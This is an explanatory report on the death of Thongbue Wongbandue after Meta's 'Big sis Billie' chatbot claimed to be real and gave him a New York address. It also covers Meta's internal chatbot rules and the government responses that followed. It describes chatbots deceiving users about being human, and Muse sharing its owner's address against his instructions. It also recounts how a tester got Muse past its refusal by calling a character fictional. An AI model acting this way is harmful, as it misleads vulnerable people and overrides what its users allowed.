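# Meta's "Big sis Billie" chatbot and the death of Thongbue Wongbandue

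## The chatbot, the conversation and the death

On the evening of 25 March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from Piscataway, New Jersey, left home to catch a train to New York City, where he expected to meet a young woman he knew from Facebook Messenger. She was in fact "Big sis Billie", a chatbot belonging to Facebook's owner, Meta. Its messages had included claims that Billie was real and a street address. Wongbandue fell on the way, injuring his head and neck, and died three days later. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, a Reuters report by Jeff Horwitz (2025), made the case public on 14 August 2025.

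### Where Billie came from

A chatbot's persona is the name, picture, character and manner of speaking that its maker gives it. A language model generates the persona's replies. This is software that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever text it receives. The maker supplies a description of the character, and the model generates each reply to fit that description and the conversation so far. No employee writes the replies, so they can give the persona details that nobody planned but that suit the character and the moment, such as an apartment or a free weekend.

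A companion chatbot is one that people use, or a company offers, mainly for friendship, emotional support or romance rather than tasks. People have to seek out well-known companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI and open an account, but Meta put its characters into messaging apps that people already had. Horwitz told Justin Hendrix (2025), in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, that Meta's companions are "literally in your inbox". Meta earns almost all of its revenue from advertising, so it has a reason to raise engagement, meaning how often and how long people use its products.

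The first Billie appeared in September 2023. In *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023), Meta presented 28 characters with "unique backstories" and said that interacting with them "should feel like talking to familiar people". About half of them had the faces of celebrities. The model and television personality Kendall Jenner played Billie, a "ride-or-die companion". In a separate notice listing the characters' social media profiles, Meta (2023) said that the famous faces represented the characters, not the celebrities themselves, and that its AI generated the replies to direct messages. Gizmodo reported at the time that Billie's Instagram biography placed her in New York City and that a grey tag on the account read "AI managed by Meta". According to one post, chatting with Billie was like having an older sister to talk to.

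The celebrity characters lasted less than a year. Business Insider's *Meta scraps celebrity AI chatbots after less than a year* (2024), dated 1 August 2024, noted that their Instagram pages already seemed to be gone. Some of the other characters lingered. According to 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook*, the remaining profiles had posted nothing since April 2024 but could still hold conversations, until renewed attention led Meta to delete them as well. Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025) puts that final removal on 3 January 2025. (Axios counts 28 profiles removed, which is hard to square with the many that had gone the year before.)

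One variant of Billie remained on Messenger after this. It was now called Big sis Billie, and a stylised picture of a different dark-haired woman had replaced Jenner. Horwitz found that it still opened conversations with the 2023 version's greeting, in which Billie introduces herself as "your older sister and confidante". Meta told Reuters that Big sis Billie is not Jenner and does not purport to be. Users create most of the thousands of chatbots on Meta's platforms by customising a template, but Meta designed Big sis Billie itself.

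When Meta launched the characters, the worry was mostly about young people. Fortune (2023) reported that autumn that some parents and child psychiatrists were alarmed. Wongbandue was an adult, and Robert Mahari of Stanford University, in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), took his case as a sign that the vulnerable group extends well beyond children and may include anyone who is lonely.

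### The conversation

Wongbandue had a stroke on his 68th birthday, in 2017. He recovered physically, but his family told Horwitz that he never regained the mental focus to work in a professional kitchen or even to cook at home. Apart from his wife and children, Facebook was his main social outlet, and he often stayed up late exchanging messages with Thai friends in distant time zones. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion, and he had recently got lost walking in his neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. The public account of his mental state in March 2025 therefore relies on his family's observations and his own messages rather than a dementia diagnosis.

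Wongbandue's entire exchange with Big sis Billie runs to about a thousand words. His first message was the letter "T", apparently a typo. After that, according to his daughter Julie, every message from the chatbot was "incredibly flirty" and ended with heart emojis.

Wongbandue at first addressed Billie as his sister. He suggested that she visit him in the United States, perhaps thinking she lived abroad, and promised "a wonderful time that you will never forget". The reply described Billie as blushing and asked whether he had in mind "a sisterly sleepover" or something more. Though his messages were often garbled, he conveyed that he had had a stroke, was confused and liked her. The chatbot's manner did not change. When he wrote "I am not going to die before I meet you", the chatbot replied that it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love".

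He seems to have tried to slow things down at this point, writing, "Well let wait and see .. let meet each other first, okay." The chatbot responded by offering to travel to New Jersey that weekend. Wongbandue declined and proposed that he visit her instead. The chatbot replied that Billie lived only 20 minutes away by car, just across the river, and could leave her apartment door unlocked for him.

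Wongbandue replied that he was going to have a heart attack, and then asked repeatedly whether she was real. The chatbot answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where she lived, it gave the address 123 Main Street, Apartment 404, in New York City, with the door code BILLIE4U. It also asked whether to expect a kiss when he arrived.

To most American readers, 123 Main Street looks like a sample address on a form. New York may come from the 2023 character's backstory, though nobody outside Meta knows what instructions the later version had. Either way, a chatbot playing a persona will tend to make up a home when asked where she lives, and say yes when asked if she is real, unless its maker has trained it to do otherwise. Meta's internal chatbot rules, the Content Risk Standards, did not restrict such claims.

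Horwitz writes that Wongbandue never expressed a wish for romantic role play, in which the chatbot speaks as the user's lover or love interest, and never initiated physical intimacy. The quoted messages support this, and they also show that he was the first to bring up a visit, before the chatbot proposed any date.

### What the screen displayed

Wongbandue's screen contained two AI disclosures, which are labels, notices or statements telling a user that they are talking to a machine. The first appeared at the top of the conversation and read, "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." The chatbot's first few messages pushed it out of view. The second was the letters "AI" in smaller type beneath Billie's name, which stayed visible.

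A blue check mark also appeared next to the profile picture. Meta says the mark is meant to signal that a profile is authentic. It was accurate in the narrow sense that the account was Meta's own, but someone wondering whether a real person was replying could easily take it as confirmation. The conversation sat at the top of Wongbandue's inbox, just above his chats with family and friends in Thailand. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that placing chatbots among direct messages, which users have learned to treat as personal, makes the chatbots seem even more human.

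Wongbandue's repeated question is good evidence that the labels had not made clear to him what Billie was. When his family opened Messenger after his fall, Julie saw at once what Billie was and told her mother, "it's an AI". Linda, a retired nurse, answered, "It's a what?", so the term "AI" was not enough even for someone without his impairment.

### 25 to 28 March

On the morning of Tuesday 25 March, Linda found her husband packing to visit a friend in New York. He had not lived in the city for decades and, as far as she knew, no longer had any friends there. He would not tell her who he was visiting. She suspected a scammer was luring him into the city to rob him.

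The family spent the day trying to keep him at home. Linda put him on the phone to Julie, who could not talk him out of going. Linda also took him on an errand to the hardware store, got him chatting with neighbours and eventually hid his phone. By early evening his son had called the police. The officers told Linda that they could not stop him from leaving, and the most they could do was persuade him to carry an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in his jacket pocket. This account is Linda's; the Piscataway police did not respond to Horwitz's questions about the visit.

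At 8:45 p.m. he set off towards the station at a jog, pulling a roller bag. The family watched the tracker travel about two miles and stop beside a Rutgers University parking lot in New Brunswick a little after 9:15. Linda was about to fetch him by car when his location jumped to the emergency room of a nearby hospital. He had fallen, and he was not breathing when the ambulance arrived. Doctors restored his pulse 15 minutes later, but tests confirmed he was brain dead. His family decided to end life support, and he died on 28 March. The cause of death on the certificate is "blunt force injuries of the neck".

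The family did not look through his phone and find Big sis Billie until the day after the fall, so nobody who argued with him on 25 March could have told him that the woman was a chatbot.

### How the story came out

Horwitz had covered Meta for six years, mostly at the *Wall Street Journal*, and was already investigating its chatbots' conversations with children when he moved to Reuters in the summer of 2025. The lead in this case was an email claiming that Meta AI had killed the sender's relative, according to *Meta AI killed my relative*, an episode of the Australian news podcast 7am. The family gave Reuters the transcript and described the events, saying they wanted to warn the public. Meta declined to comment on the death.

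On 4 May 2026 Horwitz and a Reuters colleague, Engen Tham, won the Pulitzer Prize for Beat Reporting, a category the board had last awarded in 2006 (Poynter, 2026). The Pulitzer Prizes commended their reporting on Meta's "willingness to expose users, including children, to scams and AI manipulation". Two articles in the winning entry are about chatbots, and the others are about fraudulent advertising on Meta's platforms. The prize recognises the quality of the reporting as a whole, but does not independently confirm its account of how Wongbandue died.

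The many later articles about the case are not independent investigations either. They retell the Reuters report, sometimes wrongly:

- Harrison Dupré, in *Man Falls in Love With an AI Chatbot*, has the conversation taking place on Instagram. It took place on Facebook Messenger.
- The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm* states that Billie's Instagram account went offline after the incident. That account belonged to the 2023 character, and the celebrity characters' pages had apparently disappeared by August 2024.
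- IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* has the chatbot initiating the exchanges, with no mention of the "T" that Wongbandue typed.
- The Daily Beast writes that he tripped. Reuters reported only that he fell.

Wongbandue fell on 25 March and died on 28 March. The AI Incident Database (2025), a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, records the same dates, though some retellings give different ones.

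### Did the chatbot cause the death?

The evidence is a single case report. It is good for a case report because the decisive messages survive in writing rather than only in someone's memory. But Horwitz quotes only parts of the transcript and gives no dates for the messages. The chatbot proposed a meeting "THIS WEEKEND" and Wongbandue left on a Tuesday, so some days may have passed between the invitation and the journey. It is unknown how he understood the invitation in the meantime.

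It is nevertheless hard to doubt that the chatbot's assurances led him to travel. He asked whether Billie was real, was satisfied with the answer, and asked for her address. The chatbot gave him one in New York. He then packed a bag to see a friend in New York, and his call history and text messages did not point to any other friend he might have meant. The inference is circumstantial, since he never told anyone exactly where he was going, but nothing in the published record supports another explanation.

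The connection between the journey and the death is weaker. Horwitz cites no witness to the fall and gives no specific reason for it. Wongbandue was 76 and hurrying in the dark with luggage, and the same thing could have happened on the way to see a real friend. Horwitz conceded to Hendrix that there was "a lot of bad luck" in it. OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries, calls the death "a direct consequence" of the system's outputs. That is too strong, because the chatbot's false statements gave him his reason to be out that night, but he died as the result of an accident.

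Wongbandue was the one who offered to travel. The chatbot had first proposed that Billie come to New Jersey, and if he had agreed, he might have waited at home for a visitor who never arrived. This weakens any claim that the software was trying to draw him into the city. It does less to excuse the design, because the chatbot's offer to visit was as false as the address, and it encouraged his counter-proposal and gave him a door code. It is unclear how he first came across Big sis Billie, so the case does not establish whether Meta's software steered him towards the chatbot or he opened the conversation by accident. One death also does not show how often users believe such claims, although the same chatbot gave similar invitations and assurances in Reuters' test chats four months later.

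Julie Wongbandue objected to the chatbot's lie that it was real, but not to its telling her father what he wanted to hear. Without that lie, she told Horwitz, he "would probably have been deterred" from believing that someone was waiting for him in New York.

 

I was wrong to use quotation marks there, because the wording is a paraphrase. She actually said that leaving out "I am real" would "probably have deterred him from believing there was someone in New York".

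The transcript supports her view. Wongbandue had already asked to wait and see, and he asked more than once whether Billie was real, so the answer evidently mattered to him. He resisted a day of persuasion from his family and a visit from the police, but none of them knew about Billie, so none of them could dispute the one belief on which the trip depended. However, the small "AI" under the name had not deterred him, and a confused man might have forgotten or misread a truthful reply, especially if the flirtation had continued. Her "probably" seems about right for what he would have believed at that moment in the conversation, but nobody can know whether he would still have believed it on the evening of 25 March.

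## Meta's internal chatbot rules and the company's response

As far as anyone outside Meta can tell, Big sis Billie broke no written rule by telling Wongbandue that she was real. Meta's rules on chatbot output were in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a confidential document of more than 200 pages. Horwitz saw a copy and described it in two articles published the same day, one on Wongbandue's death and one on the rules. The Pulitzer Prizes have since reproduced both articles in full.

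### What the document was for

The Content Risk Standards covered the general-purpose assistant Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The employees and contractors who build and train Meta's models used the rules to judge which outputs were acceptable.

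Those judgements matter because of how companies usually train chatbots. After a language model has learned to continue text, the company adjusts it using sample replies that people have written or graded, so that replies like the well-graded ones become more likely. Graders need a shared standard to grade consistently. When they give low grades to a kind of reply the standard lists as unacceptable, the model becomes less likely to produce it. If the standard lists that kind of reply as acceptable or leaves it out, graders have no particular reason to mark it down, and the model may keep producing it.

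The document included a caveat that its standards for acceptable outputs do not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" ones, so a permissive passage is evidence of what Meta would allow, which may fall well short of what it wanted. Even so, Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, called documents like this "some of the best documentation out there" on what to expect from such systems.

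The chatbots sometimes broke the rules. Meta's safety staff warned that the AI would do so "within a few prompts", even with a user who said they were 13, according to TechSpot's summary of an April 2025 *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Damon McCoy of New York University, an expert witness in New Mexico's child safety lawsuit against Meta, cited the company's own tests, in which its chatbots violated content policies up to 67% of the time. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, the brief notice that reports this figure, does not give the number of tests or identify the policy with the worst result.

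Any link between the rules and Billie's messages is an inference, since neither her instructions nor the model behind her is public, and Horwitz does not say when the version of the rules he saw took effect. But other Meta personas behaved similarly in the Reuters test chats. They moved from small talk to the reporter's love life and proposed themselves as partners unless firmly rebuffed. They often suggested meeting in person and claimed to be real. The Express Tribune describes a separate investigation in which chatbots imitating celebrities on Meta's platforms did much the same. Behaviour shared by so many characters probably came from the models, their training or some common instructions rather than from Billie's backstory, and the Content Risk Standards governed that shared training.

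### What the rules allowed, forbade and left out

The document allowed romantic role play with both adults and minors. Chatbots could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", and sample replies showed the limits. Chatbots could praise a child's looks but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta offered its generative AI products to anyone aged 13 or over.

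The rules also often allowed false information. In one example, a chatbot tells someone that quartz crystals are a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer. The drafters recognised that this was obviously incorrect but permitted it because "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Meta AI could also write an article claiming that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that the claim was untrue.

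Meta's rules barred Meta AI from encouraging users to break the law, using hate speech, or giving definitive legal, medical or financial advice in terms such as "I recommend". An exception to the hate speech ban allowed it to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The rules also prohibited nude images of Taylor Swift and scenes of death or gore, but allowed a picture of someone punching an elderly person. The rules on medical advice seem to have been stricter about phrasing than about truth, since a chatbot could not recommend crystals for cancer but could describe them as the usual treatment.

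Horwitz found nothing in the document that restricted chatbots from telling users they were real people or from proposing to meet them. This omission matters more to Wongbandue's death than any of the permissions. Whether the drafters overlooked the possibility or left it open on purpose, the effect on training would have been much the same. A grader who saw Billie claim to be real would have had no specific rule for marking the response down. Under the provision on accuracy, the grader would even have had reason to let the claim pass as another incorrect statement, along with the New York address she gave.

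Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies how technology companies regulate speech, was puzzled that Meta let its chatbots generate some of the material in the document. She told Horwitz that a platform allowing a user to post troubling content differs from the platform producing it itself. In her view, the law is not yet settled, but morally, ethically and technically it is "clearly a different question". Billie illustrates the difference, since no outside user helped create her character or write her messages.

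### Engagement and Zuckerberg's role

Current and former employees who worked on the design and training of Meta's chatbots told Horwitz that the rules reflected an emphasis on boosting engagement. Two of them said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, scolded product managers in 2024 for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment. Zuckerberg has been milder in public, saying that most people have far fewer friends than they would like and telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that chatbots "probably" won't replace human relationships.

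The employees are anonymous, so readers cannot judge how close they were to these meetings or whether they held a grudge. Alison Lee, who gave her name, argued that the surest way to keep people using a product is to prey on their desire for validation. She left Meta in 2023, before it released its companion chatbots, so she can offer an informed opinion about incentives but not a firsthand account of how Meta wrote these rules.

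Internal messages made public in the New Mexico case in January 2026 provide better evidence. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a reprint of Horwitz's Reuters report, quotes the summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024. According to the summary, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to "allow adults to engage in racier conversation on topics like sex". This is consistent with the insiders' accounts of his impatience, but it does not confirm the complaint about boring chatbots.

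Senior staff also objected in the messages. Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, wrote that giving adults romantic chatbots with underage personas was not "advisable or defensible", and Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual interactions could become the main way teenagers used the companions. In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

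Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. Daring Fireball's *Meta's Response to Reuters Report on 'Romance AI Chatbots' for Teenagers* (2026) relays a warning from the blog author's friend, who has long experience at a large company, that a manager's claim about what the chief executive said is not the same as the chief executive saying it. This applies most to the message about parental controls, in which an employee repeated what others had said about Zuckerberg's decision. The meeting summary is stronger evidence, but it is also in someone else's words.

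Meta's spokesman Andy Stone accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking documents". He said that even these documents show Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage romantic characters. The February 2024 messages support him on that. The selection may also have gaps because Meta withheld records. According to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*, New Mexico alleges that Meta refused to hand over all its internal records on chatbots, while Meta maintains that the documents are not relevant to the case.

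Insiders' accounts, the meeting summary and the rules all suggest that Meta wanted few limits on chatbots' romantic conversations with adults. None of this evidence shows that anyone at Meta wanted chatbots to pass themselves off as human.

### Meta's replies to Reuters

Meta declined to comment on Wongbandue's death and did not address Horwitz's questions about why its chatbots could tell users they were real or start romantic conversations. Its only statement about Billie was that the chatbot was not Kendall Jenner.

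Stone confirmed that the document was authentic. He said that Meta, after receiving Reuters' questions in August 2025, had removed the passages allowing chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role play with children, which he called "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He also acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. In a fuller statement to The Verge, which TechYes reposted, Stone distinguished the policies from "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" written by teams working through hypothetical scenarios.

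It seems more likely that someone at Meta decided to permit romance with teenagers, within limits, than that the passages allowing it were a drafting error. Reviewers could well miss some bad examples in a document of that length, but the passage on romantic conversations with children included a general rule as well as examples, and staff from three departments had approved the document. The March 2024 messages also mention work on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use.

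Stone did not describe the provisions on adults as errors. Meta left in place the rules permitting false information and romantic role play with adults, so the changes it said it had made by 14 August would not have affected a conversation with a 76-year-old. It had also not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to provide the updated document.

### Later changes for teenagers

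Meta's next changes also applied to teenagers. In late August 2025, it announced that it was revising its chatbot training to keep conversations with teenagers away from self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content (Werner, 2025, *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, on the blog of the consultancy BABL AI). In January 2026, Meta said it had removed teenagers' access to AI companions entirely, pending a new version of the chatbots. The New Mexico messages came out days later, with the trial due the following month.

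New Mexico won its lawsuit against Meta. *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a set of August slides from the New Mexico Department of Justice, puts the total judgment at $942 million and lists five years of court-supervised reforms, including time limits for under-18s and an end to overnight notifications. The list does not mention chatbots. The lawsuit made Meta's internal arguments about them public, but it does not seem to have produced a rule on what chatbots may tell people.

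In August 2025, Robert Mahari told Tech Policy Press he worried that policymakers would rely too heavily on age limits and leave out vulnerable adults. Meta's own changes also relied too heavily on age limits and left those adults out.

### The rules for adults now

Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September 2026, is the clearest example of the company's current attitude towards adults. It is an AI agent, meaning a chatbot that can also carry out tasks in other apps, and Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that it "actually does the work". People talk to it in something like a text thread. They can name it, create an avatar and customise how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). This lets users give Muse a persona, though Meta does not present it mainly as a companion.

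Muse's terms require users to be at least 18 and prohibit intimate images of people who have not consented. Sexual conversation is allowed. In October 2026, WIRED journalist Reece Rogers got Muse to write sexually explicit messages. *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣* (林, 2026) reports the response of Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts, who said that adults can choose such conversations and that the company does not block what it regards as lawful adult behaviour. *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos* (Loupia, 2026) also describes Meta as standing by its product. Meta's response is close to the position that the 2024 meeting summary attributes to Zuckerberg.

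User choice is a reasonable defence when an adult asks for a sexual conversation and knows the chatbot is software. It does not apply to Wongbandue, who by Horwitz's account never asked for romance and was unsure whether Billie was a person.

A test in November 2026 suggests that some of Muse's other limits are weak. In *No One Is Like This*, Cole (2026) describes how Vanniall, an adult performer, posed as one of her own fans and asked Muse to play her at a convention. Muse declined to portray a real person who never says no, and declined again when she suggested it could infer her consent from her professional work. But it agreed to play a "fictional" character indistinguishable from her, and then escalated every sexual advance. Vanniall knew Muse was an AI and was deliberately probing its safeguards, so her test does not show how it would answer someone who sincerely asked whether it was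 human.

An incident in Toronto comes closer to Wongbandue's case. It rests on the word of tech reviewer Matt Robb, as relayed in *Muse Said He Was Home*, a post on the commentary blog Chatbots Behaving Badly. Robb let Muse handle messages about a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace and gave it his address as the pickup point. Muse accepted a lower offer and sent the buyer the address without checking with Robb. When the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter, Muse wrote, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. He says he then told Muse to stop sharing his address, but it did so again when he tested it with friends. If his account is right, a Meta product was still telling people in late 2026 that someone was waiting for them at an address when nobody was.

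### Whether Meta withdrew Billie

There appears to be no public record of whether or when Meta withdrew Big sis Billie from Messenger. heise online's *Meta switches off AI characters* lists Billie among the characters no longer accessible after the January 2025 shutdown, but this must mean the 2023 character, since Wongbandue was chatting with the Messenger version about two months later. Meta's stated reason for the shutdown was a bug that affected people's ability to block the accounts, not safety. A spokeswoman told CNN that the accounts were an early experiment and that Meta was removing them to fix the bug, as Fortune (2025) reported.

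The last dated appearance of Big sis Billie is in Reuters' test chats, four months after Wongbandue died. The chatbot invited the reporter on a date at Blu33, a rooftop bar near Penn Station in Manhattan. Unlike the apartment it offered Wongbandue, Blu33 is real, and a user could have gone there to wait. Neither Meta's replies to Reuters nor its spokesmen's later remarks on the New Mexico case and Muse explained what had gone wrong with Billie.

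## What Congress, regulators and states did

The first letter from Congress to Meta about the Reuters reports came a day after they appeared and was about children. Most of the letters, hearings and bills of the next few months were also about children, although Wongbandue was 76 when he died. Senators who work on issues affecting older people began to take up his case in November 2025, and in July 2026 one of them introduced a bill whose announcement mentioned his death.

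### Warnings before August 2025

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to Meta in September 2023, the month the first Billie appeared. In a later letter, Markey (2025) recalled accusing the company of "rushing out a product prematurely" and urging it to keep minors away from its chatbots. Kevin Martin, Meta's vice-president for North American policy, replied that October and confirmed that Meta trained its models on teenagers' conversations as well as adults'. Markey says the company ignored his question about whether it had studied the social and emotional effects of chatbots on young users.

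On 29 April 2025, after Wongbandue's death but before Reuters made it public, Blackburn and Blumenthal (2025), the Senate sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act, told Meta to stop its chatbots having romantic or sexual conversations with minors. They were responding to that month's *Wall Street Journal* investigation and asked for internal documents by 13 May. Marsha Blackburn later said that Meta had sent them nothing "worth anything". She also quoted an unnamed Meta spokesman, who had dismissed the use described in the *Journal* as so manufactured that it was "hypothetical". The spokesman was talking about sexual conversations with minors, but Wongbandue had already died after taking one of Meta's flirtatious personas seriously in ordinary use.

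The other warning, which was closer to Wongbandue's case, came from Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey and three other Democratic senators, who wrote to Meta about chatbots that claimed to be licensed therapists. Users had made these characters with Instagram's AI Studio, and one told a reporter that it was a licensed psychologist and invented credentials. The senators asked how Meta would ensure that "no users are deceived" in this way. They also asked about people sharing intimate thoughts with chatbots they "mistakenly believe to be real friends", and they did not limit either question to minors.

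### The letters of August and September 2025

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime. On 15 August, Hawley (2025) told Zuckerberg that the subcommittee would investigate whether Meta's products enabled "exploitation, deception, or other criminal harms to children". He quoted the Content Risk Standards on what a chatbot could tell an eight-year-old about their body, but did not mention Wongbandue.

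Hawley demanded documents that went beyond that purpose. He wanted every draft and final version of the rules, and records showing who had decided to change them and why. He also wanted incident logs and post-mortems (internal reviews of what went wrong) on subjects including romantic role play, medical advice and "in-person meetups". The request covered any internal review by Meta of Billie's invitation to Wongbandue. The deadline was 19 September.

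On 19 August ten members of the U.S. Senate (2025), led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii and including Hawley, sent Zuckerberg 11 questions. Ten were about children or teenagers, and the other was about changes to Meta's chatbot policies during 2025. The senators wrote that relationships with Meta's chatbots had already had "disastrous consequences" and cited Horwitz's article on the death in a footnote, but did not say what had happened. They then asked Meta to make its AI disclosures more visible so that children would understand that the personas are not real people, although the article they cited was about an adult who had not understood this.

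Other officials also focused on children. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning them against harming children. On 8 September, Markey repeated his 2023 request and asked Meta for the Content Risk Standards and an explanation of how it had approved and used them. He cited Reuters' article on the standards but not its article on the death.

The focus on children is understandable, because senators could quote the passage on romantic conversations with children from a document that Meta had confirmed as authentic. They could only point to the lack of a rule against a chatbot claiming to be real, as Billie did, and that is harder to cite in a letter. Children's safety online also has unusual support from both parties, as Richard Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, remarked at its hearing later in September.

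### Hawley's hearing and document requests

"We're going to hear today about children," Hawley said as he opened the hearing on 16 September (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, official record, 2025). Three parents testified about their sons. Two of the boys, aged 14 and 16, had died by suicide, and the third was in residential treatment after harming himself. The chatbots in these cases came from Character.AI and OpenAI.

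The evidence about Meta came from Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online. Its researchers had tested Meta AI using accounts for 14-year-olds. Even when their messages obviously referred to suicide, only about one in five conversations triggered appropriate help.

Nobody mentioned Wongbandue, and Hawley quoted only Meta's rules about children. Some of the testimony was still relevant to Wongbandue's case. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association said that many chatbots "are built to deceive us into believing that they are human", and asked Congress to require clear and persistent disclosure. Matthew Raine, the father of the 16-year-old, said he would not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old that way either.

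Senator Josh Hawley had invited Zuckerberg to come or to send someone, but Meta sent nobody. Two days later Hawley widened the inquiry to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, as his office announced in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). His new letter to Meta contained 14 requests, due on 17 October (Hawley, 2025). The list was longer than his first but further from what had happened to Wongbandue, because this time he asked only about incidents involving children and teenagers and did not ask about chatbots that propose meetings. A few requests still concerned users of any age, such as those on features meant to increase engagement and on the ways chatbots simulate relationships.

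Neither Hawley's letters nor the hearing record shows what Meta handed over. The record lists three documents that Hawley submitted, none of which came from Meta, and contains no findings by the subcommittee. The record closed before the October deadline, so the absence of Meta documents does not show that Meta refused.

### The FTC and the Senate's Aging Committee

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened its own inquiry on 11 September 2025. It sent 6(b) orders to seven companies, including Meta. Companies must answer these demands for information, which the FTC uses to study an industry rather than to prosecute anyone. The chair of a House hearing two months later described the inquiry as an effort to learn how the companies protect children and teenagers, according to Rev's transcript, *Chatbot Congressional Hearing*.

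On 3 November, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, asked the Senate's Special Committee on Aging to hold a hearing on chatbots and older Americans (Kelly, 2025). He described Wongbandue's death without naming him and said the meeting Wongbandue was travelling to had been "arranged by the bot", although it was Wongbandue who had offered to travel. Kelly also cited a 75-year-old widow who talked to a companion chatbot for up to five hours a day and could go weeks without speaking to a person. He thought such software might comfort people while deepening their loneliness.

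In February 2026 the leaders of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026), Rick Scott and Kirsten Gillibrand, named Wongbandue and told his story in a letter to the FTC's chairman. They objected that the FTC had mentioned vulnerable groups "such as children and the elderly" when it authorised the inquiry, but its orders divided users under 25 into several age groups and put everyone 25 or older into one. A company could answer in full without the FTC learning whether its chatbots harm people in their seventies more often than people in their thirties. Scott and Gillibrand asked the FTC to look specifically at older adults and people with disabilities, and to brief the committee's staff by 27 February.

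They were right about the age groups, but better ones would still not identify someone like Wongbandue, whose difficulties came from a stroke as well as from age. The request to include disability therefore matters just as much.

The hearing Kelly had requested almost nine months earlier took place on 29 July 2026, but its main subject was fraud. The witnesses listed for the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026) included a scam victim and a representative of the banks' trade association, but nobody from a chatbot company. Wongbandue's wife had also suspected a scammer, but the published messages from Billie contain no request for money, and no criminal was impersonating anyone. Meta's own product made the false claims, so the usual advice about gift cards and wire transfers would not have helped the family.

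The Senate Special Committee on Aging published *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) the same day. The report recommends companion chatbots as a possible remedy for loneliness. Its main example is ElliQ, a talking device that more than 800 older New Yorkers received in a state pilot. The report credits ElliQ with a 95% drop in feelings of loneliness, but that figure comes from the pilot itself and the report mentions no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of the device's effect. The figure does help explain why the committee has not proposed keeping older people away from companion chatbots.

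Gillibrand and Kelly put more pointed questions in writing that day. They wrote to nine companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Character Technologies and Luka, the maker of Replika, according to *Kelly, Gillibrand Press AI Companies to Strengthen Protections for Seniors*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office. In the letter to OpenAI, the two members of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) again named Wongbandue, and this time Billie as well. They asked for:

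- the number of users in seven age groups, three of them covering people aged 65 and over
- any records the company keeps of deaths, hospitalisations and financial losses among its users
- the safeguards it has for people with cognitive impairment, and whether its products watch for signs of confusion
- how it checks that older users can tell AI-generated replies from human ones
- whether it can alert relatives or caregivers to a worrying conversation, and what that means for privacy.

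Wongbandue's family might have learned about Billie from an alert of the last kind in time to argue with him, though he had chosen not to tell them who he was visiting. The senators asked for answers by 31 August 2026. They took their definition of a companion product from the FTC's order of the previous year but cited no results from the FTC's inquiry.

### Laws and bills

New York and Maine had already passed AI disclosure laws when Horwitz wrote about the death, and California followed in October 2025 with SB 243. Some bills in Congress, such as the U.S. House of Representatives' *SAFE BOTs Act* (2025), protect only minors. Others, such as the U.S. Senate's *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026* (2026) and the People First Chatbot Act, cover everyone. The People First Chatbot Act follows Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model text that three advocacy groups wrote.

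| Measure | Whom it protects | Main rule on AI disclosure | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's companion law | All users | Notice at the start and at least every three hours | In force since November 2025 |
| Maine's chatbot law | Consumers | Notice if a reasonable consumer could take the chatbot for a human | Enacted in 2025 |
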